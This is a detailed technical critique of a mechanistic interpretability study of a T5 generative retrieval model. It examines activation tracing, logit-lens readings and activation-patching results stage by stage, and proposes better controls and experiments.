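A component can have a long output vector without mattering much to the model's prediction. Yu and Ananiadou (2023) tested this on single neurons in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They had GPT2-large complete sentences that call for a fact, and set ten MLP neurons per sentence to zero, chosen by various criteria. Zeroing the neurons with the longest output vectors barely changed the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer, from 0.361 to 0.363, while zeroing those that most increased the answer's log probability lowered it to 0.201. The size of a whole layer's output can also be a poor guide to its importance. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the late layers change the residual stream less than the early ones but matter just as much for the next word.

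Tracing by dot products did better in Yu and Ananiadou's tests. They used it to find 1,000 MLP neurons in the shallower layers that feed the attention neurons most important for the answer. Zeroing these MLP neurons reduced mean reciprocal rank by 92% in GPT2-large and 87% in Llama-7B, whereas zeroing 1,000 random neurons reduced it by 0.8%. The method can therefore find components that the output depends on, although Yu and Ananiadou started from neurons they had already selected for raising the answer's probability.

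Reusch and Belinkov instead started from every active neuron, but an active neuron does not necessarily affect the ranking. Ignoring normalisation, a neuron with activation a and output vector o directly changes a document's logit by a × (w · o), where w is the document's row in the unembedding matrix. If o is at right angles to every document's row, the neuron can be strongly active without directly changing any document's logit. Weighting each neuron by its effect on the correct document's logit would show what activates the neurons that matter for ranking.

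The averages also leave out inactive neurons. Some of these would promote the wrong documents if they were active, so a component that keeps them inactive may be as useful as one that activates the right neurons, but the averages don't count this effect.

Selecting active neurons creates a further bias, because a neuron is more likely to be active if its input vector points the same way as the stream. Even if input vectors pointed in random directions, the active neurons would therefore appear to draw mostly on whichever components make up most of the stream. On average, a component with output c would contribute the following share of their input:

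expected share = (c · r) / ‖r‖²

In the example above, this formula gives 135% for the priming MLPs and 9% for bridging cross-attention. The actual neuron has −40% and 120%, respectively, so its input vector is tuned to cross-attention.

By this standard, the link from cross-attention to the interaction neurons has better support than the link from the priming MLPs to cross-attention. The negative cosines suggest that the output of the priming MLPs makes up much of the stream. Random neurons would then probably get most of their activation from the priming MLPs, so it is informative that the interaction neurons get most of theirs from cross-attention. The priming MLPs' large contribution to cross-attention is closer to what chance would produce. Reusch and Belinkov report no comparison with random vectors, though one would be easy to run for both links.

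The tracing of cross-attention can also assign a component a contribution that has no effect on attention. The softmax depends only on differences between the query tokens' scores, so if the priming MLPs raise every token's score by 5, the tracing assigns them a contribution of 5 even though the attention weights don't change. Subtracting a component's average contribution to the other tokens' scores would correct for this.

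Finally, Reusch and Belinkov set the borders between the stages by looking at the plots, not by a statistical criterion. They suggest that priming may last longer than seven layers in the models with larger collections, where the MLPs of the first two stages seem about equally important. They published tracing results only for NQ10k, and these results group contributions by stage, so a different border would change them. If priming ended at layer 8, for example, its share would include two more MLPs. Reporting contributions layer by layer would avoid this dependence and show whether the chain shifts to later layers as the collection grows.

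## Reading intermediate states as words and document identifiers

Tracing activations shows which components feed which others, but not what information they pass on. To find out, Reusch and Belinkov translated vectors from inside the decoder into the model's vocabulary of words and document identifiers.

### The logit lens

A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix once, to the final state. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a state from an earlier layer:

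lens(r) = W_U · norm(r)

This gives every token a score, as if the model had skipped all the remaining layers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that nostalgebraist tested it on GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the predictions get closer to the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. The method can work because each layer only adds to the stream, which makes it easy, though not necessary, for all layers to use the same coordinates.

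The final state is a sum, so researchers can also apply the lens to a single term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists earlier studies that did this for MLPs and attention heads.

The made-up model from earlier has an unembedding matrix with the rows (3, 0, 0, 0) for document A, (0, −3, 3, 0) for B and (0, 3, 0, 3) for C. This example adds the row (2, −1, 2, 0) for the word "books". The scores below omit normalisation, which does not affect their order here.

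| Vector under the lens | "books" | A | B | C | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after cross-attention, (3, 0, 2, 0) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 | "books" |
| Final stream, (4, −4, 2, 0) | 16 | 12 | 18 | −12 | B |
| Cross-attention output alone, (2, −1, 1, 0) | 7 | 6 | 6 | −3 | "books" |
| MLP output alone, (1, −4, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 12 | −12 | B |

The word ranks first until the MLPs put document B first. But ranks do not depend on a vector's length. If the MLP output were a hundred times shorter, B would still rank first under the lens, but the output would be too small to change the final order.

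### How the relevant document reaches Rank 1

Reusch and Belinkov applied the lens to the residual stream after each of the 24 decoder layers. They tracked the rank of the relevant document, the average rank of document identifiers and the average rank of all other tokens, and averaged each over the correct queries.

All five models behave similarly. In the early layers, identifiers as a group rise in rank and words fall. The relevant document at first moves with the other identifiers, then climbs gradually and reaches rank 1 in the last layer. That layer's MLP also pushes the words still ranked near the top below the identifiers.

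The paper uses "lower ranks" confusingly, to mean nearer to first place when describing the priming stage and further from it when describing the last layer. On their project page, Reusch and Belinkov write that the last layer moves words to "high ranks" so that the model predicts only identifiers. This fits the paper's definition, in which a low rank is good.

The model can favour identifiers over words at this early stage without using the query, because every correct output in training is an identifier. This fits the evidence that the priming MLPs write nearly the same vector for every query on NQ10k.

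The group averages are harder to interpret for large collections. T5 has roughly 32,000 word tokens, so the average ranks would be about as follows if the two groups were evenly mixed or completely separated:

| | Both groups, evenly mixed | Identifiers, all ahead of words | Words, all behind identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ10k (10,000 documents) | 21,000 | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| NQ320k (220,000 documents) | 126,000 | 110,000 | 236,000 |

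On NQ320k, even completely separating document identifiers from words would hardly change the identifiers' average rank. A relevant document in the better half of all ranks may therefore rank no higher than a typical identifier, so its lead over the average identifier is more informative than its rank.

The gradual climb could also come from averaging over queries. Suppose the relevant document jumps straight from rank 5,000 to rank 1, at layer 18 for a third of the queries, layer 20 for another third and layer 22 for the rest. The average rank would fall from 5,000 to 3,334, then 1,667, then 1, which looks like steady refinement even though each query changed in a single jump. Plotting individual queries would show whether their ranks improve gradually or all at once.

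Reusch and Belinkov's printed formula for the lens includes the same ReLU as their formula for the model's output. But under the lens, relevant documents end at Rank 1, as they do in the actual model, which suggests that the calculation had no ReLU either.

They then applied the lens to individual component outputs. The relevant document's rank improves gradually over the layers for MLP outputs, much as it does in the full stream, but shows no clear trend for cross-attention outputs.

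### Ranking documents with one type of component

These curves suggest that only the MLPs write the ranking into the stream. Reusch and Belinkov tested this on NQ10k. They ran the model normally, so that every component received its usual input, and then computed the logits from the outputs of one component type alone. Because the MLPs still respond to what cross-attention wrote, the test measures only what each component type contributes to the logits directly.

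With MLP outputs alone, the relevant document stays at Rank 1 for 67% of the correct queries and drops to between Rank 2 and Rank 10 for the other 33%. With cross-attention outputs alone, the relevant document falls below Rank 100 for every query. Reusch and Belinkov conclude that cross-attention does not directly influence the ranking and only passes information to the MLPs.

The MLP result supports most of this. The MLPs put one document ahead of 9,999 others and all the words for two thirds of the queries, which is strong evidence that they do most of the direct ranking. But the document loses first place for the other third, which is a large share, even if Reusch and Belinkov call the drop slight. For those queries, something else in the sum decides between the leading candidates. If the MLPs give one document 10 points and another 9.5, an extra 0.6 for the second reverses their order.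 That extra contribution could come from cross-attention, self-attention or the start token, and the test does not separate them.

The cross-attention result is weaker than it seems, because the ranking apparently includes words as well as document identifiers. Reusch's slides illustrate the calculation with a single sorted list of both. If the cross-attention outputs scored 200 words highest, followed by the relevant document, that document would be at Rank 201 and count as a failure, even though it ranked above every other document. Individual cross-attention heads mostly give their highest scores to words, so almost any identifier would probably land below Rank 100.

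Late cross-attention may also lower all document identifiers in the ranking. On NQ10k, its outputs point almost directly away from those of the priming MLPs. If the priming output raises all identifiers, a vector in the opposite direction lowers them all, including the relevant one. Ranking the documents only against each other would remove both problems. It would also help with the plot of cross-attention outputs by layer, where words ranked among the documents could hide a trend in how the documents rank.

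### What cross-attention writes

To see what cross-attention passes to the MLPs, Reusch and Belinkov applied the lens to the output of every cross-attention head in the bridging stage. They calculated the percentage of document identifiers among the highest-scoring tokens, averaging over layers, heads and correct queries.

| Identifiers among the | NQ10k | NQ100k | NQ320k | Trivia-QA | Trivia-QA QG |
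|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 10 (%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| top 100 (%) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| top 1,000 (%) | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 8.58 | 2.68 |

If tokens were ranked randomly, identifiers would make up the same share of the top tokens as of the whole vocabulary. For NQ10k, this share is 10,000 out of about 42,000, or 24%. It is about 76% for NQ100k and 87% for NQ320k. The measured shares in the top 1,000 are about 10 times lower on NQ10k and about 150 times lower on the two larger collections.

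The top 1,000 still contains some identifiers, on average 23 (2.30%) for NQ10k and 86 for Trivia-QA. Reusch's slides summarise the finding as "No Document IDs!", which is a fair description of the top 10 but not of the top 1,000.

The comparison with chance also assumes that identifier rows and word rows have equal norms. They may not, because the word rows come from T5's pretraining and the identifier rows from the much shorter retrieval training. Rows with larger norms produce more extreme scores and so take more of the top places.

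A rough calculation suggests that a difference in row length could produce roughly the identifier shares measured on NQ10k, even if a head's output contained no information about words or documents. If the output pointed in a random direction and word rows were 1.5 times as long as identifier rows, the scores in each group would follow a normal distribution with a spread proportional to row length. Identifiers would then make up about 2.5% of the top 1,000 tokens and 0.2% of the top 100, compared with the measured 2.30% and 0.10%. On NQ320k, word rows would have to be about 2.2 times as long as identifier rows to explain the share in the top 1,000.

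The low shares alone therefore do not show that cross-attention's output encodes words. Using cosine similarity instead of dot products would remove the effect of vector length. Researchers could also get a baseline for each model by passing random vectors through the same unembedding matrix and counting the document identifiers among the top tokens.

### Words related to the query

The individual words are better evidence, since a random vector would not produce a list of tokens related to the query. Reusch and Belinkov give these examples from NQ10k:

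| Layer and head | Query | Top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12, head 8 | will there be a sequel to baytown outlaws | erneut, successor, similarly, repris, continuation |
| 14, head 2 | who wrote the harry potter books | about, written, about, tailored, privire |
| 16, head 1 | who wrote the harry potter books | books, ouvrage, books, authors, book |
| 16, head 1 | who won the football championship in 2002 | year, YEAR, Year, year, jahr |
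| 16, head 1 | will there be a sequel to baytown outlaws | town, towns, city, Town, village |
| 16, head 13 | who won the football championship in 2002 | football, Football, fotbal, soccer, NFL |

Several of the words are not English. "Ouvrage" is French for a written work, "jahr" is German for year, and "fotbal" is Romanian for football. "Erneut" is German for again, and "repris" is French for resumed. "Privire", which looks out of place, is part of a Romanian phrase meaning "about". T5's pretraining included translation from English into these three languages, so it is unsurprising that translations have similar vectors.

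Reusch and Belinkov compare this to query expansion, in which a search system adds related terms to a query so that it also matches documents that use different words. Under this interpretation, cross-attention turns "football" into a wider set of terms, which then activate the MLP neurons for suitable documents. Researchers have described similar query expansion in dense retrievers.

A simpler explanation is that the head copies one word. A vector that means "football" will have a high dot product with the rows for "soccer" and "fotbal" because those rows are similar to the row for "football". The lens would then list all of them even if the head had added nothing to the query. Applying the lens to T5's ordinary vector for "football" would help distinguish the two explanations. If the same neighbours appeared in about the same order, there would be little reason to say that the head expands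 the query.

Head 1 in layer 16 fits the copying explanation. Its tokens concern books for one query, years for another and towns for the third, which suggests that it passes on whatever part of the query it attends to. The town tokens would also be a poor expansion, since *The Baytown Outlaws* is a film and adding "city" and "village" to a search for its sequel would hardly help. The head seems to have picked up the "town" in "baytown" without the rest of the name. The tokens for "sequel" fit the expansion explanation better, since "successor" and "continuation" could plausibly match a document that never uses that word.

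The table also shows only six of the 528 head outputs that three queries produce in the bridging stage, which has 11 layers with 16 heads each. Reusch and Belinkov do not explain how they chose the six. People or another model could judge a random sample to estimate how many heads write words related to the query.

Above all, no experiment shows that these words cause the retrieval. The MLP neurons in the interaction stage do not read the stream through the unembedding matrix, and their input vectors could respond to a part of the cross-attention output that does not resemble any word. Researchers could test this by keeping only the part of each head's output that the unembedding rows for its top ten words can reproduce. If the model still found the right document, the words would be enough for retrieval. If it failed, but succeeded with only the removed part, the neurons would be using information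 other than those words.

Reusch and Belinkov write that the results "might indicate" communication through words, and that it could be left over from T5's pretraining, which consisted of predicting words.

### Criticism of the logit lens

The lens is least reliable in the middle layers, where the bridging stage lies and where Reusch and Belinkov rely on it most. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes its failure there as well documented. The usual explanation is that the coordinates change with depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that the method is correlational, because it shows which tokens a vector resembles but does not test what the model does with them.

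Belrose and colleagues measured these problems in decoder-only language models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. They also found that the lens's predictions were biased towards certain tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction under the lens differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ greatly in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

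A bias of this kind would be particularly misleading in a retrieval model. If the lens favoured words over identifiers at the middle layers, identifiers would seem to be missing from the output of cross-attention even if the heads had written them. The readable examples show that the lens extracts some real information from these layers, but they don't show what it misses.

The model may also use information that does not appear among the top tokens, as *PatchLens* (2026) cautions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which represent a task and can make a model perform it when researchers add them to its state. It finds that some function vectors steer a model even though the logit lens cannot decode them. Cross-attention could likewise pass on information about particular documents without any identifier appearing in the top 1,000.

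### Alternatives to the logit lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed, adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(r) = lens(A r + b)

They freeze the model and train the matrix A and the vector b so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In their tests, the tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the plain lens and had far less bias. Removing the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output. The lens therefore relies at least partly on features that the model uses.

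In a generative retrieval model, the added matrix could itself learn some of the matching between queries and documents, as could a layer trained to connect the encoder and decoder. Researchers would again have to test it on documents left out of its training. Without that test, the relevant document might rank highly at layer 15 only because the matrix can predict it from the residual stream, not because the model has already identified it.

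The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtains its correction from the model itself. It measures how a small change to the stream at one layer changes the final state, and averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix J replaces all the later layers:

Jacobian lens(r) = softmax(W_U · norm(J r))

The method recovers meaningful words from some layers where the plain lens gives uninterpretable results, but its output is still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. It identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as atomic identifiers, so it cannot identify multi-token names like "Baytown Outlaws".

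Averaging could make the lens miss documents in a retrieval model. If the neurons that promote a particular document are active for only a few queries, an average over 1,000 mostly unrelated queries would contain almost none of their effect, so the lens might show words but not the document. Calculating the effect separately for each query would avoid this, but the lens would no longer describe the model's general behaviour.

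None of these methods reads the encoder, because its residual stream does not continue into the decoder. In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) instead pass the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer to the complete decoder. They asked Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, for the capitals of 193 countries. Asked "What is the capital of Colombia?", the 3-billion-parameter model repeated the question when the decoder received encoder layer 8, answered correctly from layer 12, and gave "Buenos Aires" from layer 19 before returning to the right answer at layer 24. For questions with normal capitalisation, all three model sizes did better with some intermediate layer than with the last one.

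The same method would extend the encoder swaps by showing how much of T5's encoder a retrieval model needs. Researchers would have to check whether the decoder outputs the right identifier, since it may output some identifier whatever it receives. In another experiment, Langedijk and colleagues gave random noise to a decoder trained on logic problems, and it still produced answers in the correct format.

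## Removing and replacing decoder components

Reusch and Belinkov used activation patching to test whether retrieval would fail without particular components. They changed the outputs of selected components while the model ran and checked whether the relevant document stayed at Rank 1. Tracing and the logit lens cannot test this because they only describe an ordinary run of the model.

### Three kinds of replacement

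A component's output c for a query q has a part that is the same for every query and a part that varies:

c(q) = m + d(q)

Here m is the component's average output over the correct queries, and d(q) is the difference between its output for query q and that average. Zero patching removes both parts, which tests whether the model needs the component. Mean patching removes only d(q), so the component still adds m but no information about the query. If zero patching causes many failures and mean patching causes few, the model depends on the component but not on anything query-specific in its output.

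The third replacement tests what retrieval training changed. Reusch and Belinkov ran the same query through the original pretrained T5-large and used its output for a component to replace the output of the same component in the retrieval model. If the retrieval model still finds the document, retrieval training has not changed the component's output in a way that matters for this query.

In each experiment, the researchers patched one type of component in every layer of one stage. They report the percentage of correct queries for which the relevant document lost first place. The published percentages fit samples of 396 correct queries for NQ10k and 561 for NQ320k, so a difference of one percentage point is about four to six queries.

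### The priming MLPs of NQ10k

The difference between zeroing and averaging is largest for the MLPs of the priming stage (layers 0–6). On NQ10k, zeroing them moved the relevant document out of first place for 92.86% of the correct queries, while averaging them did so for only 0.76% (3 of 396). The model therefore needs some output from these seven MLPs, but that output can be the same for every query. This fits the tracing results, in which the priming MLPs contribute most to where cross-attention attends.

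The 92.86% is harder to interpret than the 0.76%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, because a component's neutral state need not be zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers unusual inputs and so make relevant components fail too.

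T5's normalisation illustrates this risk. Suppose the stream is (10, 1) after the priming stage, and the MLPs wrote the 10. Normalisation divides both entries by √50.5 ≈ 7.1, so later components receive 0.14 as the second entry. If researchers zero the MLPs' output, the stream becomes (0, 1), normalisation divides by √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and the second entry becomes 1.41, ten times as large. A cross-attention head that normally spreads its attention over several query words might then put nearly all of it on one.

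The late layers may add to the damage. On NQ10k, their outputs point almost directly away from those of the priming MLPs. If the late layers write much the same vector regardless of what the priming MLPs do, zeroing those MLPs leaves a large negative vector in the residual stream with nothing to offset it. The document could then lose first place even if cross-attention still found the right words.

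A narrower experiment would remove the priming output only from cross-attention's input and leave it in the residual stream for everything else. If retrieval still failed for most queries, that would be much better evidence that these MLPs matter because they direct cross-attention.

### Results by stage

The table gives the percentage of correct queries lost under zero and mean patching.

| Component and stage | NQ10k, zero | NQ10k, mean | NQ320k, zero | NQ320k, mean | Trivia-QA, zero | Trivia-QA, mean |
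|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, priming | 1.52 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 12.58 | 14.62 |
| Self-attention, bridging | 2.27 | 2.02 | 4.46 | 5.35 | 14.78 | 16.62 |
| Self-attention, interaction | 6.57 | 6.06 | 11.23 | 11.76 | 19.97 | 20.93 |
| Cross-attention, priming | 4.29 | 4.55 | 15.86 | 16.04 | 15.29 | 18.14 |
| Cross-attention, bridging | 21.72 | 20.45 | 50.62 | 53.30 | 64.20 | 54.44 |
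| Cross-attention, interaction | 39.65 | 42.93 | 41.89 | 50.80 | 60.02 | 71.43 |
| MLPs, priming | 92.86 | 0.76 | 34.40 | 3.39 | 29.89 | 14.70 |
| MLPs, bridging | 7.83 | 5.56 | 30.30 | 17.47 | 16.94 | 17.58 |
| MLPs, interaction | 96.72 | 48.23 | 99.28 | 71.48 | 97.51 | 61.67 |

Reusch and Belinkov conclude that the model does not need self-attention, that it needs cross-attention in the bridging and interaction stages, and that the MLPs do query-specific work mainly in the interaction stage. The largest losses in the table support this, but the account fits NQ10k much better than it fits the other two models.

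Without the MLPs of the priming stage, about two thirds of the correct queries remain correct on NQ320k and Trivia-QA. Reusch and Belinkov's statement on their project page that these MLPs cannot be removed is therefore too strong for those two datasets, though it is nearly true of NQ10k. On NQ320k, zeroing the bridging MLPs reduces performance almost as much as zeroing the priming MLPs, which fits the suggestion that priming lasts longer in that model.

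The priming stage also sometimes depends on the query. Averaging its MLPs loses 14.70% of the correct queries on Trivia-QA, about as many as averaging the bridging MLPs. Removing cross-attention from this stage loses more than 15% on both larger models, so some query information that enters before layer 7 is evidently useful.

The cross-attention results depend on the kind of patch. Reusch and Belinkov write that in the models with larger datasets, patching cross-attention does the most harm in the bridging stage. Zeroing on Trivia-QA supports this, with a loss of 64.20% in the bridging stage and 60.02% in the interaction stage. Averaging reverses the order, with a loss of 54.44% in the bridging stage and 71.43% in the interaction stage. On NQ320k, the loss under averaging is larger in the bridging stage by 2.5 points, or 14 queries.

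These comparisons also favour the bridging stage because it has 11 layers, while the interaction stage has six. In all three models, zeroing cross-attention causes a larger average loss per layer in the interaction stage than in the bridging stage. On NQ320k, the losses are 7.0 and 4.6 points per layer, respectively. Averaging is only a rough correction, because losses do not simply add up across layers. Patching windows of equal width, such as layers 0–5, then 1–6 and so on, would give a fairer comparison that does not depend on where the stages begin.

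### When averaging does more harm than zeroing

In 13 of the 27 pairs in the table, averaging loses more queries than zeroing. The largest difference is 11 points, for late cross-attention on Trivia-QA. These results are odd if averaging removes only part of what zeroing removes.

One likely reason is that the average cross-attention output over hundreds of queries mixes content from all of them, such as "football" and "books". This mixture could activate neurons for the wrong documents, whereas a zero vector adds nothing.

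Mean patching can therefore overstate how much the model needs query-specific content. The average and zero are both constants, so neither lets the component pass on information about the query. The fairest test would use the constant that harms performance least. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists such a method, optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that minimises the model's loss.

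Zero is itself a constant, so the loss with the best constant is at most the smaller of the two published losses. For late cross-attention on Trivia-QA, this upper limit is 60.02%, not 71.43%. The limit for the bridging stage is 54.44%, so the interaction stage's limit is still higher. For the priming MLPs on Trivia-QA, the limit stays at 14.70%, and a better constant might reduce the loss below that.

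### Ranking with constant late MLPs

The interaction MLPs seem to be the part of the decoder that ranks the documents. Setting their output to zero destroys retrieval in all three models, but replacing it with its average still leaves the right document at Rank 1 for 52% of the queries that the unmodified model answered correctly on NQ10k, 29% on NQ320k and 38% on Trivia-QA.

These numbers are high, given that the replaced components should do nearly all the ranking. Once Reusch and Belinkov replace the outputs of the six MLPs with their averages, the MLPs add the same total to each document's score for every query, apart from a common scaling, so they cannot favour a Harry Potter article for one query and a football article for another. On NQ10k, the other components still rank the right document first out of 10,000 for 205 queries.

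Cross-attention, which brings in the query, is the most likely source, since replacing the bridging MLPs' outputs with their averages does little harm by itself on NQ10k. The unembedding matrix could then do some of the matching, since a document's row may have a high dot product with the cross-attention heads' output.

This conflicts with Reusch and Belinkov's conclusion that cross-attention does not directly influence the ranking. However, their test used cross-attention outputs alone and probably ranked words together with documents. In the averaged model, the late MLPs still add their constant vector, which may be enough to lower the words in the ranking so that cross-attention determines the order of the documents.

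The same explanation would account for much of the gap between zeroing and averaging. Without any late MLPs, words probably outrank the document identifiers, so the query counts as a failure even if the right document ranks above all the others. Ranking only the documents would separate the two kinds of failure here too.

### The reduced model

Reusch and Belinkov next combined the patches that did the least harm. They removed self-attention from all 24 layers and cross-attention from the seven priming layers. They also replaced the 18 MLPs of the priming and bridging stages with their average outputs. Of the original 72 components, this leaves the following active:

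11 bridging cross-attention + 6 interaction cross-attention + 6 interaction MLPs = 23

In this reduced model, nothing in the first seven layers depends on the query. The stream always reaches layer 7 in the same state, the start token's embedding plus seven fixed vectors:

r = r_start + m₀ + m₁ + … + m₆

A search system could store this sum and skip the seven layers. It could also replace each of the 18 bridging MLPs with one stored average vector. Each MLP has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has an input and an output vector of 1,024 entries, so the 18 vectors would replace about 151 million weights. Reusch and Belinkov mention faster inference as a possible benefit, although the encoder would still have to process the whole query.

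They tested the reduced models on all test queries, including those the original models answer incorrectly. The percentages in brackets compare each score with the unmodified model's. R@5 presumably stands for recall, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first five results.

| Model | Hits@1 | R@5 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ10k | 38.0 (94%) | 56.9 (98%) | 62.0 (97%) |
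| NQ100k | 17.6 (78%) | 35.1 (82%) | 41.2 (82%) |
| NQ320k | 16.4 (82%) | 33.6 (84%) | 42.0 (88%) |
| Trivia-QA | 49.7 (82%) | 55.3 (86%) | 75.0 (91%) |
| Trivia-QA QG | 38.9 (78%) | 41.6 (80%) | 58.0 (87%) |

The strongest evidence for the three-stage account is that every model keeps at least 78% of its Hits@1 when its decoder can use the query only through late cross-attention and late MLPs. Reusch and Belinkov did not retrain the models to compensate for the missing components. Still, a loss of up to 22% is large, and only NQ10k comes close to its original performance.

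The reduced model retains 82% of the full model's score, but it may not answer 82% of the same queries correctly, because it may lose some and gain others that the full model got wrong. On Trivia-QA, removing only self-attention from the interaction stage made the model fail on 19.97% of the queries it had answered correctly. The reduced model lacks that component and many more, yet its Hits@1 falls by only 18%. New correct answers may make up for some of the losses, or the patches may partly offset one another. Counting the gained and lost queries would show which explanation is right.

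The experiment shows that the remaining components are nearly sufficient, but not that they are essential, as Reusch and Belinkov call them. Nor has anybody shown that 23 is the minimum, although their project page uses the term "minimal model". Removing a component from any single layer of the full model had no visible effect, so some of the 23 could well be unnecessary.

### Outputs from pretrained T5

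The T5 replacements test how much of this mechanism existed before retrieval training. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of correct queries lost. The number in brackets, calculated from the published results, is the share of the zero-patching loss that using T5's output prevents.

| Component and stage | NQ10k | NQ320k | Trivia-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs, priming | 5.30 (94%) | 14.62 (58%) | 11.94 (60%) |
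| MLPs, bridging | 7.07 (10%) | 14.62 (52%) | 8.01 (53%) |
| MLPs, interaction | 74.49 (23%) | 92.69 (7%) | 81.45 (16%) |
| Cross-attention, bridging | 17.93 (17%) | 24.96 (51%) | 21.31 (67%) |
| Cross-attention, interaction | 34.09 (14%) | 33.16 (21%) | 41.38 (31%) |

The interaction MLPs stand out in all three models. T5 has no document identifiers, so its late MLPs would not be expected to favour the right one. Reusch and Belinkov infer that the interaction MLPs learned most of what is specific to the collection, while the priming MLPs and much of the bridging cross-attention were already suitable after pretraining.

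Zeroing the priming MLPs in the NQ10k model ruins retrieval, but replacing their output with that of the pretrained T5 works almost as well as keeping the trained output. The pretrained T5 therefore already provides nearly everything that later components need from these MLPs.

How well T5's output replaces that of bridging cross-attention depends on the model. On NQ320k and Trivia-QA, it prevents at least half of the loss that zeroing causes. On NQ10k, using T5's output loses 71 queries (17.93%), compared with 86 for zeroing. That loss looks small mainly because the NQ10k model depends less on bridging cross-attention, not because T5's output is a good substitute.

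The replacement outputs come from a separate run of T5, where the late MLPs receive a stream produced by T5's own encoder and earlier decoder layers. A component's output could therefore differ even if retrieval training had left its weights unchanged. To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers could insert T5's version of one component into the retrieval model and run it on the retrieval model's own stream.

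Reusch and Belinkov suggest adjusting only the necessary components to make training faster. A more direct test would be to freeze the priming and bridging layers during training. If the model learned to retrieve as well as an ordinary one, pretraining would clearly have supplied enough of the mechanism, though ordinary training might still change those layers.

### Why single-layer patches had no effect

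Before patching whole stages, Reusch and Belinkov patched each component one layer at a time and saw no drop in performance. They suggest that the model recovers, possibly because its components are redundant.

A simpler explanation is that the experiments measured rank, which can stay the same while the document's lead shrinks. Suppose each of the six interaction MLPs raises the right document's logit by 3 relative to its closest rival, and everything else lowers it by 8. The document leads by 6 × 3 − 8 = 10. Removing one MLP reduces the lead to 7, removing three reduces it to 1, and only the fourth removal drops the document from first place. In this example, no MLP duplicates another's work or changes its output when others are removed. Measuring the lead in logits would show an effect from the first removal.

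Components may also respond to one another. Researchers call it self-repair when the removal of one component changes the outputs of others so that the behaviour partly survives. The term suggests a backup that switches on in an emergency, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is part of normal operation. They studied language models that judge statements as true or false. In each model they identified one or two neurons that carry more than half of the effect on the answer, then varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. For a later component, they found that the contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

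E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in an ordinary run, so it works against the answer. When researchers remove the signal, it contributes +1. Its contribution rises by 3 only because it no longer opposes the signal, though the rise can look like compensation for the signal's removal. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. Of the 81 later directions they tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

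This account probably does not cover every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from the language model Pythia-410M one by one. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, as counterweights should. But other heads, acting as backups, increased their contribution only when the ten heads were fully absent, not when the experimenters blocked only the ten heads' direct input to them. The removal must therefore have triggered the backup response indirectly.

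The late components of NQ10k may be counterweights, because they point away from what the priming MLPs wrote. To test this, researchers could scale one layer's output to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% and measure how much each later component contributes to the right document's logit. Contributions that change linearly with the scaling would fit the account of Ahmad and colleagues, while a sudden jump would suggest a backup. Contributions that stay the same would suggest that the right document's lead was simply large enough to survive the change. The self-repair results above all come from decoder-only models, so it is unclear which of these explanations applies to T5.

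### Replacing one query's output with another's

Replacing a component's output with zeros or an average can break retrieval, but it can't redirect the model to another query's document. Patching in the output from a different query would be more informative. If researchers inserted the bridging cross-attention output for "who wrote the harry potter books" into a run on the 2002 football championship, and the model then returned the Harry Potter document, that would be good evidence that these components carry the subject of the search. Reusch and Belinkov describe this design in their background section, with prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but did not use it in their experiments.

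*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls replacing a component's output with its output from another query probably the most principled choice, because the model produces every replacement naturally, while it may not produce an average. Suppose a neuron's input is +4 for half the queries and −4 for the other half. ReLU turns these into 4 and 0, so the neuron's average activation is 2. If researchers average the input first, it is 0, and the neuron outputs 0 for every query. Inserting outputs from many other queries one at a time and then averaging the results avoids this problem.

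The second query determines what the experiment can find. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching between Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that respond to both being political leaders. In a retrieval model, swapping between author questions about two different books would test for the identity of the book, while swapping between questions about the same book's author and date would test for the type of question.

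### Which queries the experiments used

The averages have a similar limitation. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean patching deletes what varies across the chosen examples and keeps what they share. The NQ10k averages all come from questions that people typed into Google and that the model answered correctly. If the priming MLPs encode that the input is a question, the average preserves this. The 0.76% therefore shows only that these MLPs need not distinguish between such questions. They might still behave differently for keyword searches or for the document passages the model saw in training.

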